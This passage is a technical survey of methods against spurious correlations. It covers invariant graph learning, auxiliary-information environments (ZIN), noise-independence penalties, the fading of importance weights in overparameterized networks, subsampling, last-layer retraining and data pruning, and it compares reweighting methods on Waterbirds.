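Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, make the same argument for graphs. Each graph has a stable piece, which does not match the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment, and a spurious piece, which does not match it with a probability $\beta_e$ that depends on the environment. If $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta_e$ is 0.1 in one environment and 0.3 in the other, each piece fails to match the label 20% of the time in the pooled data, so swapping their roles would leave the pooled data unchanged.

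Generating new environments does not solve the problem. Some methods, including the one in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, split each graph into a supposedly stable piece and a remainder, then combine pieces from different graphs, giving each new graph the label of its supposedly stable piece. If the method has confused the two, the new environments reinforce the mistake, because the truly stable piece is paired with random labels and, in a two-class problem, agrees with the label only half of the time.

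Chen and colleagues tested this on graphs with three classes. MoleOOD and GIL infer environment labels and then look for an invariant subgraph. The columns show how strong the stable and spurious correlations are in the training data. The spurious correlation is absent from the test data.

| | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
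| ERM with a subgraph extractor | 83.8% | 83.1% | 53.4% | 38.3% |
| MoleOOD | 49.9% | 49.9% | 38.5% | 34.8% |
| GIL | 83.5% | 82.7% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| GALA | 84.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 72.5% |

MoleOOD did worse than ERM in every setting. GIL did worse than plain ERM only in the last setting, and by less than the standard deviation across runs. GIL's apparent advantage in the first two settings comes from its architecture, because ERM with the same kind of subgraph extractor did just as well. On eight more realistic datasets, ERM averaged 65.8, GIL 63.7, and MoleOOD 61.8.

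GALA, the paper's own method, trains an assistant classifier by ERM and separates the graphs it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. It then looks for the subgraph that graphs of the same class share across the two groups. Chen and colleagues argue that this becomes possible if the spurious correlation varies between environments and if, in each environment, one of the two correlations is stronger than the other.

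These assumptions do not distinguish World A from World B. Colour agrees with the label more often than shape does in all four of their environments, so both worlds meet the conditions. The paper's proof of impossibility also holds when the strengths are unequal. The theorem that supports GALA needs a further condition on how the spurious subgraphs differ between the two groups, which nobody can check without knowing which subgraphs are spurious.

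GALA's good results are probably partly due to the validation data. In the synthetic validation sets, the spurious correlation was up to 0.2 weaker than in training. In the validation set for a graph version of Colored MNIST, the colours were reversed, as in the test set. That dataset also accounts for most of GALA's lead over ERM on realistic data, which shrinks from 7.9 points to 2.2 without it.

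### Time and place as extra evidence

Lin and colleagues propose to break the tie with auxiliary information $Z$, such as the time or place at which someone collected each example. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns examples to $K$ environments. It then compares one shared classifier $\omega$ with a separate classifier $\omega_k$ for each environment:

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

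The bracket is positive if a separate classifier can improve on the shared one, which means the features in $\Phi$ relate to the label differently in that environment. Like EIIL, ZIN searches for the most damaging split, but $\rho$ takes only $Z$ as input.

Two conditions on $Z$ are needed. In terms of the entropy $H$, the remaining uncertainty about the label, they are

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho$$

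$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for some }\rho$$

The first condition requires that no split by $Z$ make the stable features $X_v$ look unstable. The second requires that, for every spurious feature $X_s^k$, some split reveal its instability. Lin and colleagues prove that, given a sufficiently flexible classifier and some further assumptions about how features combine, ZIN selects the stable features if both conditions hold and fails if either is violated.

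Suppose that in World A the first environment covers one year and the second covers the next. Knowing the year leaves the uncertainty about the label given shape unchanged, but lowers the uncertainty given colour from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. This difference is small, so detecting it may take many examples, but it correctly identifies colour as the feature whose relation to the label changes between environments.

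If $\rho$ could also use the label, it could separate the examples whose colour agrees with the label from the rest, leaving no uncertainty about the label given colour within each group. Splitting by whether shape agrees with the label would do the same for shape, so any imperfect feature could be made to look unstable, which violates the first condition. Lin and colleagues prove that this problem affects any method that can assign each example to an environment freely, as EIIL does. In EIIL, the reference classifier determines which feature the split makes look unstable.

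The first condition also excludes any $Z$ that directly causes the label or results from it. A photo's location is suitable because it affects the label only through which animal was there, but a hospital with its own diagnostic criteria is unsuitable because it affects the label directly. Chen and colleagues object that such requirements cannot be verified without more assumptions, and that suitable information is often unavailable for graphs.

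Suitable information can help a great deal when it exists. In a simulation, the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second, while the stable feature agreed 90% of the time throughout. In the worst of four test environments, accuracy was 57.3% for ERM, 16.8% for EIIL, 85.4% for ZIN and 85.5% for IRM with the true environments. On real house prices, with the year of construction as $Z$, the mean squared error on newer houses was 0.476 for ERM, 0.334 for ZIN and 0.963 for EIIL. Adding the year to EIIL's inputs did not lower its error.

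Results on two image datasets are harder to interpret. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the task was to recognize smiles, which were correlated with gender in the training data. With seven other attributes as $Z$, ZIN raised the worst test accuracy from 47.6% to 67.3%. But one of the seven was high cheekbones, which may partly result from smiling, and that would violate the first condition. The other task was to classify land cover seen from satellites, with Africa as the test region. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate variables, compared with 58.3% for ERM and 64.8% for EIIL. Lin and colleagues say ZIN did worse with climate variables because climate itself helps to predict land cover.

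### Structural assumptions and synthetic environments

An assumption about how the label arises can also make the stable variables identifiable from pooled data. Stable learning assumes that unstable variables add no information about the label once the stable ones are known. This would identify the stable variables, but it is false for Colored MNIST, where colour does add information. Shape alone matches the label with probability 0.75, but when shape and colour agree, both match it with probability 0.94.

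Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, use a different assumption to recover a causal predictor from one distribution. Their method predicts a numerical outcome and assumes that

$$Y=g_0(X)+\varepsilon$$

where $g_0$ is the causal function and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $g_0(X)$. The average squared error of $g_0$ is then the same for low predictions as for high ones. The inputs may include effects of the outcome, as long as $g_0$ does not use them.

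The method creates synthetic environments by reweighting examples according to the prediction $g(X)$. These weights leave the relation between $X$ and $Y$ unchanged and do not depend on how badly the model fits an example. If the average error is the same at every level of prediction, no such reweighting changes the overall error. It is enough to check the groups of examples with predictions below each threshold $s$, so the penalty is

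$$T(g)=\int\Big(E\big[R_g\mathbf 1\{g(X)\le s\}\big]-E[R_g]\,P(g(X)\le s)\Big)^2dP_g(s)$$

where $R_g=(Y-g(X))^2$ and $P_g$ is the distribution of the predictions. The method minimizes $E[R_g]+\lambda T(g)$.

In one simulation, the outcome had one cause and one effect among the inputs, and all the noise came from distributions with two peaks. Least squares used both inputs, and its error rose from 2.86 on data like the training data to between 8.93 and 13.86 when the mechanism behind the effect changed. With a very large $\lambda$, the new method nearly recovered the causal function, and its error stayed between 4.01 and 4.03 in every setting.

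This does not contradict Theorem 1, which allows the rival process to take any form. The rival that swaps cause and effect reproduces the same data, but its noise usually depends on its prediction, so assuming independent additive noise usually excludes it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the causal reading of their equation can't be tested on a single distribution.

The method fails if the rival predictor also has independent additive noise. Let $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$ and $X_2=Y+\varepsilon'$, where $X_1$ and both noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The causal predictor is $X_1$, with a mean squared error of 1. Least squares gives $(X_1+X_2)/2$, whose error is 0.5 at every level of prediction. Both predictors have a penalty of zero, so the method selects least squares for every $\lambda$. If the effect of $Y$ on $X_2$ reverses, so that $X_2=-Y+\varepsilon'$,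 the error of the least-squares predictor rises to 3.5, while the causal predictor's stays at 1.

Yang and colleagues exclude such cases by also assuming that no function with zero penalty is correlated with the noise $\varepsilon$. This assumption can't be tested from one distribution either. Their statistical test can reject a function whose error varies with its prediction, but passing the test doesn't show that a function is causal.

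Although the theory covers only continuous predictions, the same criterion can be tried on Worlds A and B. With labels coded 0 and 1, a predictor based on shape outputs 0.25 or 0.75 and has an average squared error of 0.1875 at both values. A predictor based on colour outputs 0.15 or 0.85 and has an error of 0.1275 at both. Both predictors meet the criterion, and the one based on colour is chosen because its error is lower. This choice is correct in World B and wrong in World A, as the theorem requires.

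Results on more complex data are less clear. In a nonlinear simulation, the best setting reduced the largest error across three shifts from 5.01 to 2.30, but the causal function had an error of about 1. Yang and colleagues also predicted the activity of one gene from nine others and tested on 50 environments, each with a different gene suppressed. When trained only on untreated cells, their method had a largest error of 0.741, compared with 1.113 for least squares. When ten labelled interventions were added, a method that compares observed environments had a largest error of 0.688, compared with 0.729 for the new penalty applied within each environment. In the gene experiments that varied the number of interventions, they chose each method's settings by its test error because there is no established way to choose $\lambda$ from training data.

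## Large networks that ignore weights, and removing examples instead

Even correct weights may have little effect on a large network. An overparameterized network, which has enough parameters to classify every training example correctly, can bring the weighted loss and the ordinary loss close to zero at the same time, so training on either may lead to the same classifier.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed this in experiments that gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough epochs most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading in a small replication.

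### How the weights drop out

Take a linear classifier with parameters $\theta$ and labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1. The margin of an example is $m_i=y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$, which is positive when the classifier is right. The weighted logistic loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\log\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big)$$

Suppose the data are separable, so that some $\theta$ gives every example a positive margin. Doubling this $\theta$ doubles the margins and lowers every term of the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite $\theta$, and gradient descent keeps making $\theta$ longer. Once the margins are large, each term is close to

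$$w_i\,e^{-m_i}=e^{-(m_i-\log w_i)}$$

A weight of 20 thus has the same effect as subtracting 3 from the margin, which matters a great deal for margins near 3 and hardly at all for margins near 300. Now write $\theta=ru$, where $r$ is the length of $\theta$ and $u$ its direction. The exponent becomes

$$-r\Big(y_i\,u\cdot x_i-\frac{\log w_i}{r}\Big)$$

As $r$ grows, the part that contains the weight goes to zero, and the examples with the smallest $y_i\,u\cdot x_i$ dominate the loss. The direction approaches

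$$\arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,u\cdot x_i$$

This is the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest example as far from the boundary as possible. The weights do not appear in it.

With squared error, any $\theta$ that fits all the labels exactly has zero loss under every set of weights. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm, whatever the weights are.

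For the logistic loss, the argument requires separable data, positive weights, almost no regularization and very long training. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extends the analysis to deep networks. In the limit, giving an example a weight of 0.001 doesn't change the classifier, but a weight of zero can, because it removes the example from the minimum that defines the margin.

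### Larger models and smaller groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how this affects groups such as the cows on sand. They weighted each example by one over its group's share of the training data. For the 1,000 cow and camel photographs, these weights have the same 19 to 1 ratio as inverse probability weights.

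They then varied the model's size. On CelebA, where blond men are rare, they trained an image network to recognize blond hair and increased its width from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they fit a logistic regression to up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed network.

| | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group accuracy in testing |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 74.4% |
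| CelebA, networks that fit every training image | 0% | Below 40% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit every training image | 0% | At most 57.6% |

Average accuracy improved with model size, while worst-group accuracy fell. Without weights, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, so the weights helped the small models.

Sagawa and colleagues used simulated data with 3,000 examples, which let them change one property at a time. Making the model larger no longer did harm when either the spurious feature contained only noise or the groups were the same size.

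### What a large model memorizes

A large model can classify the cows on sand by learning the shape of a cow or by memorizing each picture. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours classifiers that fit all the training data while memorizing the fewest examples.

Their theoretical model gives each example one stable feature, one spurious feature and a high-dimensional noise vector. With enough dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to $\theta$ then changes that example's score but barely affects the others, which amounts to memorizing that example. Each memorized example also makes $\theta$ longer. The maximum-margin classifier has the same direction as the shortest $\theta$ that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so maximizing the margin penalizes memorization.

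Let $n_{\min}$ be the number of examples that break the spurious rule, and let $\sigma^2$ be the squared length of a noise vector. With constants $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\gamma_3$, the bounds are

$$\|\theta_{\text{spurious}}\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2},\qquad \|\theta_{\text{stable}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2}$$

Because the stable feature in this model is noisy, a classifier that uses it has to memorize a fixed share of all examples, while one that uses the spurious feature has to memorize only the examples where that feature doesn't match the label.

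The cow photographs need the same kind of noise, so suppose again that the animal is too blurred to identify in 100 of them. The counts are then as follows:

| Training set | Photographs | Memorized under the grass rule | Memorized under the shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, with any positive weights | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 25 from each group | 100 | 50 | 10 |

Weights leave these counts unchanged, but after most of the typical photographs are discarded, the shape rule requires less memorizing than the grass rule. If every animal were clearly visible, the shape rule would require no memorizing, and this account would not explain why a large network would rely on grass.

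The theorem covers an extreme case in which at most one in 2,001 examples is an exception. In that case, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, whatever the weights, while a small weighted model can stay below one quarter. The simulations showed the same pattern when 10% of examples were exceptions.

### Discarding most of the majority

Sagawa and colleagues tested subsampling, which randomly discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. This left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On the remaining CelebA images, a large network reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy and 88.9% average accuracy, compared with 74.4% and 88.7% for the small network trained with weights on all the images. After subsampling, larger models improved both worst-group and average accuracy.

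Extreme values may also explain why discarding examples helps. The maximum-margin boundary depends on the outermost members of each class, and these tend to lie further from the mean in a larger class. The largest of 950 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.2 for the largest of 50. With these class sizes, the boundary is therefore about half a standard deviation too close to the smaller class. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) reports that Chaudhuri and colleagues used extreme value theory to show that discarding can reduce the error on the worst class for several distributions.

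When weighting does work, removing examples wastes more data. Subsampling leaves 100 of the cow photographs, while inverse probability weighting gives an effective sample size of 190. When the imbalance is mild, as in Tan and colleagues' tests, the choice may make little difference.

### Keeping the weights effective

One remedy is to stop training early. Suppose a common class sits at −1 on a line and a rare class at 1, and the rare class has 19 times the total weight. The classifier's score is $ax+b$. For a given slope $a$, the weights shift the boundary from the maximum-margin position of 0 to about $-\log(19)/(2a)$, which is −0.29 for a slope of 5 and −0.03 for a slope of 50. Because the slope grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, reaching a slope of 50 takes more than $10^{19}$ times as many steps as reaching 5.

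The limit can therefore be irrelevant in practice. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, retrained the last layers of several networks for ten times the usual number of steps, and the layers still had not converged to the maximum-margin classifier. The theory explains the direction of training, but not how close a particular network has come to the limit.

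Strong regularization also keeps $\theta$ short. When Sagawa and colleagues increased the penalty on squared parameters, their large weighted models improved on the worst group but did worse on average. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of a weight then depends on how strong the penalty is, an apparently unrelated setting. In the one-dimensional example, a weight of 19 moves the boundary ten times as far at a slope of 5 as at a slope of 50.

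Without weights, a penalty can even strengthen a spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse unweighted regression where the outcome depends only on the stable feature. Take one stable and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, a correlation of 0.9 between them, and a true coefficient of 1 on the stable one. With ample data and no penalty, regression finds the correct coefficients, 1 and 0. An effective penalty of 0.1 changes them to 0.73 and 0.23, because spreading the coefficient over two correlated features reduces the sum of squares. (A very large penalty shrinks both towards zero.)

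Overparameterization acts like such a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a random features model, a network whose first layer stays random and whose parameters far outnumber the training examples. Its predictions approach those of a linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n}+\frac{\lambda}{N}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of each of the two features, $N$ the number of parameters and $\lambda$ the user-set penalty. The constants $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the network's activation function. The result is positive even when $\lambda$ is zero, so a large model can use the spurious feature without any deliberate regularization. Removing this reliance also raises error on familiar data. Under the paper's conditions, the penalty that minimizes this error lies in a range where reliance on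 the spurious feature is still increasing.

A different loss can preserve the effect of group sizes however long training lasts. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, study the loss

$$\omega_g\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta_g m+\iota_g}\big)$$

where $g$ is the example's group and $m$ its margin. For large margins this is close to $\omega_g e^{\iota_g}e^{-\Delta_g m}$. The added term $\iota_g$ thus works like a weight and fades like one, but $\Delta_g$ multiplies the margin and does not fade. If $\Delta_g$ equals the group's share of the data, it is 0.95 for the typical cow and camel photographs and 0.05 for the exceptions. Training then gives the examples margins in proportion to $1/\Delta_g$, or 1.05 and 20. These are the inverse probability weights from the cow table, now in the role of target margins.

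Behnia and colleagues prove that the worst-group error can become very small even under extreme imbalance. The proof covers linear classifiers on Gaussian data, with group labels in training and a stable signal at least as strong as the spurious one. It also requires the number of dimensions to grow faster than the square of the number of examples.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining avoids the problem by first training the whole network by ERM, then freezing everything except the final linear layer and retraining that layer on held-out examples, with weights or a balanced sample.

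Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, explain why retraining only the last layer can be enough. Ordinary networks usually learn the stable features well despite the spurious correlation, and the last layer has few enough parameters to learn from a small held-out set. Their method needs no group labels. It gives harder held-out examples more weight, in proportion to $e^{-\gamma p_i}$ with a correction for class size, where $p_i$ is the first network's probability for the correct label. If that probability is 0.95 for typical photographs and 0.05 for exceptions, $\gamma=3.27$ gives the familiar ratio of 19 to 1.

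Held-out data also tend not to be separable by the last layer's features, so the weights continue to matter. Stromberg and colleagues calculate the best weight for a rare class when the number of features $d$ is a fixed fraction $\delta=d/n$ of the number of retraining examples. If the rare class makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, the weight that equalizes the two classes' errors is

$$\rho=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

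The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. With $\pi=0.2$ and $\delta=0.2$, that ratio is 4, but the best weight is 7. For class centres four standard deviations apart, the paper's equations give an error on the worse class of 5.5% with a weight of 7, 5.6% with a weight of 4, and 9.1% after discarding examples to balance the classes. The exact weight matters little in this case, but weighting works clearly better than discarding. Sagawa and colleagues found the reverse for large models that fit all their training data.

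If $\delta$ reaches $2\pi$, no finite weight can equalize the errors. For a class with a 5% share ($\pi = 0.05$), $\delta$ must therefore stay below 0.1, which means more than ten examples per feature. The theory assumes squared error and Gaussian features, and it covers rare classes, not groups within a class. Real networks may need fewer examples than the size of the last layer suggests, because the inputs to that layer may vary mostly along a few dimensions. In one CelebA task, three dimensions captured 99% of the variance in those inputs.

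Hill and colleagues found that retraining does not remove a bias by itself. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the training and held-out sets, and retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On CelebA, weighting the classes worked very poorly when the whole network was trained. Balancing the classes was useful when retraining only the last layer, which could not simply fit every example, and it brought worst-group accuracy back to about the level of the best class-balanced network.

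### Removing hard examples that contain the cue

Subsampling discards typical examples at random. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, argue that a small, identifiable part of these examples causes most of the harm. They rank examples by their error early in training, $\|p(x_i)-y_i\|_2$, the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With two classes, the error is 0.14 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 1.27 if it gives 0.1.

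They ranked ordinary photographs by difficulty, then drew a vertical line through 100 images of one class (2% of that class). When they chose the 100 easiest images, the trained network almost never assigned other images with a line to that class, because the easy images already had enough information without it. When they chose the 100 hardest, the network misclassified nearly all test images of another class that had the line.

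The result was similar for text. The task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cue was the word "never", added to 100 of about 57,500 contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the cue, 55.2% with the cue in the easiest examples and 1.0% with it in the hardest.

In a third test, the network had to tell men from women in CelebA photographs. Half of the 5,000 men wore glasses and none of the 5,000 women did. Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest, did not help. Given these group sizes, the 10% is 250 images, or 2.5% of the data, although the paper reports 1%. Weighting could not have balanced these data, because they included no women with glasses.

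Choosing those 250 images required knowing who wore glasses. Without this knowledge, the method removes the hardest examples of each class, in equal proportions. This works when the spurious signal is weak. In the CelebA test, men with glasses were spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest images, so the hardest images included the harmful ones. Removing a small share of the hardest images again raised accuracy on women with glasses. In a similar test with 59 pictures of dog sleds and 100 of skis, the network mistook fewer dog sleds for skis after the removal. Mulchandani and Kim tuned no settings for these results.

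When the spurious signal is strong, the same rule backfires, because the cue makes examples easy and the hardest ones are mostly those without it. In the cow photographs, the rule would remove the cows on sand, whereas FNDCD only lowers their weight. Mulchandani and Kim therefore use group labels and remove the hardest examples among those that contain the cue. On the sentence task, with its original bias towards negation words, this raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 75.9% and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.1%.

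Sagawa and colleagues' memorization account may explain why removing so few examples can be enough. Of the 100 blurred cow and camel photographs, 95 have the usual background. Removing those 95 cuts the number of photographs the shape rule must memorize from 100 to 5, while the grass rule must still memorize 50. Subsampling also leaves the shape rule with less to memorize than the grass rule, but it discards 900 photographs.

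### Separating two kinds of difficulty

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, try to make such a selection without group labels. They object that a single difficulty score mostly measures the spurious feature. For a simplified network, they prove that bias-aligned examples have a lower expected loss than bias-conflicting ones early in training if

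$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of aligned examples, and $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and stable features. With 95% aligned examples, the spurious feature has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the stable one.

The method gives each example two scores, which are its average losses in two networks over the course of training. The first, a biased network, trains with weights that are updated after every epoch to favour examples it already fits. An example with three times the median loss gets a weight of 0.05. The second network then trains with the biased network's log-probabilities added to its own outputs, so it gains little from learning a cue the biased network has already learned.

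The method first selects the examples that are hard for the biased network, which should be the exceptions. It fills the remaining places from the other examples, favoring those that are easy for the second network. If the selection must be very small, the method draws from all levels of difficulty to preserve variety.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy after ordinary training with balanced classes. Training used a tenth of the data in every row except the first. The early-error score is the one Mulchandani and Kim use. In Colored MNIST, 99.5% of examples were aligned. MetaShift and UrbanCars contain photographs whose surroundings are spuriously correlated with the class.

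| Examples kept | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random tenth | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Easiest tenth by early error | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| Hardest tenth by early error | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Random, with equal groups | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| Fazla and Hashemi | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

On both photograph datasets, keeping the examples that a single score ranked hardest worked worse than keeping a random tenth. On UrbanCars, the new method did no better than randomly selecting equal numbers from each group, so its gain there probably comes from balancing the groups without labels. Its lead on the other datasets suggests that which examples are kept within each group also matters, though the equal-group result on Colored MNIST varied by almost 14 points between runs.

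Fazla and Hashemi keep most of the examples that are hard because the cue is misleading, and prefer to discard those where the cue is helpful but the object is hard to recognize. Mulchandani and Kim also remove this second kind when they have group labels. Their rule for weak signals removes hard examples of every kind, so it is safe only if the cue has little influence on which examples are hard.

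### Lost data and lost rare cases

Most pruning methods aim to save computation without reducing average accuracy, but average accuracy can hide damage to small groups. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared five scores and five selection rules on ten datasets. Selections that gave similar average accuracy differed widely in worst-group accuracy. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) also found that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

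Random subsampling can lose rare cases by chance. If 5 of the 475 cows on grass are calves, a random sample of 25 will miss them all about three times in four. Removing the hardest examples may lose calves systematically, because a network has few calves to learn from.

Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, tested whether easy or hard examples can be removed with less harm to accuracy. On clean data, they could remove the easiest 40% of a CIFAR-10 training set and 90% of an MNIST one with almost no loss of accuracy. But when they removed nearly all the examples, keeping a random selection worked better than keeping either the hardest or the easiest. Examples that had been redundant became important once little data remained.

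When some labels were wrong, removing hard examples first worked better than removing easy ones first, the reverse of the result with correct labels. Mislabelled examples tend to be among the hardest, so removing easy examples first left a growing share of mislabelled ones, and accuracy collapsed. Removing hard examples first initially improved accuracy.

The timing of removal also matters. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), the learned correlation barely changed when examples with the spurious pattern were deleted from the training set and training continued for 70 epochs. A network that already fits the remaining examples has little loss left to reduce, so it may need to be retrained from scratch.

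A method that keeps exceptions to the bias can also keep mislabelled examples, because both are hard for a biased network. Suppose again that an annotator has labelled 20 of the camels on sand as cows. For a network that uses only the ground, these 20 will be as hard as the 50 real exceptions. If Fazla and Hashemi's rule selects 100 photographs, it will keep all 70, and the share of wrong labels will rise from 2% to 20%, compared with 11% under inverse probability weighting.

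## Waterbirds: inferred weights compared on one benchmark

Most recent papers on inferred weights include Waterbirds among their datasets, so it is the most convenient benchmark for comparing methods. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographed birds onto land or water backgrounds from another collection. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds.

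| Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 |

In the training set, 95% of the birds have a matching background, the same share as in the cow and camel photographs. In the validation and test sets, half of the birds of each kind are on land and half are on water.

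A classifier that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but misclassify every bird in two of the four groups, so papers report worst-group accuracy. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network had an average accuracy of 97.3% but only 60.0% on its worst group.

Average accuracies can be misleading because papers compute them differently. For ERM, Liu and colleagues report 97.3%, while Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports 85.8%. Liu and colleagues weight the four groups by their shares of the training set, while Kumar uses their shares of the test set. Weighted by training shares, Kumar's network would score 97.0%, so the two networks are about equally accurate.

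### How the blur test and POTER set their weights

Kumar starts from a network that has fitted the training set, so nearly every image has a low loss and the loss no longer identifies the exceptions. Kumar therefore blurs each training image and checks whether the predicted class changes. Predictions on the exceptions should change more easily because the network has memorized those images.

The prediction changed for 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Because the last two groups are so large, only 169 of the 462 images flagged by a changed prediction showed a bird on the background unusual for its class. Kumar then divides each class into flagged and unflagged images and gives each of the four resulting sets the same total weight, so a flagged waterbird counts about 14 times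 as much as an unflagged one.

Blurring might also work simply because it removes the fine detail of the bird and keeps the broad colours of the background, so a network that uses both is left mostly with the background. If the spurious cue were a fine detail, such as a pair of glasses, blurring could remove the cue instead and flag the typical images. Kumar tested one type of blur on one dataset, with one training run per method.

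POTER, the method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, does not use the network's errors at all. It compares the training images with a reference set, which consists of the 599 validation images whose background does not match the bird. An image network trained on other data turns each picture $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$. Within each class, POTER then looks for the cheapest way to move the training images' total mass onto the reference images:

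$$\min_{\pi\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x'_j)\|^2,\qquad \sum_j\pi_{ij}=\frac1n,\quad \sum_i\pi_{ij}=\frac1m$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from training image $i$ to reference image $j$, and the class has $n$ training and $m$ reference images. (The program adds a small smoothing term.) The solution also gives each training image a number $f_i$, the rate at which the total cost would rise if that image had more mass. The sample weight is

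$$w_i\propto e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. POTER then gives both classes the same total weight and caps the largest weights.

Many training images resemble a typical landbird on land, and they must all be matched to the same few reference images, so extra mass there is heavily penalised and the image gets a low weight. Accounting for this overlap improved worst-group accuracy to 90.9% with POTER, from 76.7% when the same reference set was used to weight each image by its distance to its nearest neighbours.

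The next table shows how much of the total weight each group receives, calculated from the published flag rates and average weights.

| Group | No weights | Blur test | POTER | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 41% | 23% | 25% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 13% | 12% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 37% | 41% | 25% |

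The blur test raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true groups. Landbirds on water gained little weight, and their accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% when using the true groups. Worst-group accuracy does not show this second shortfall. The blur test also raised the waterbirds' share from 23% to 50%. Kumar reports no run that balances the classes without the test, so part of the gain may come from class balance.

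POTER gives waterbirds on land about half the weight they would have if the groups were weighted equally, yet its worst-group accuracy is higher than Kumar's with true groups. The training procedures differ, so this is weak evidence of which weights are better. POTER's weights also vary widely within groups. Among landbirds on water, a quarter have weights below 0.34 and another quarter above 7.79.

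### Recent results and older reference points

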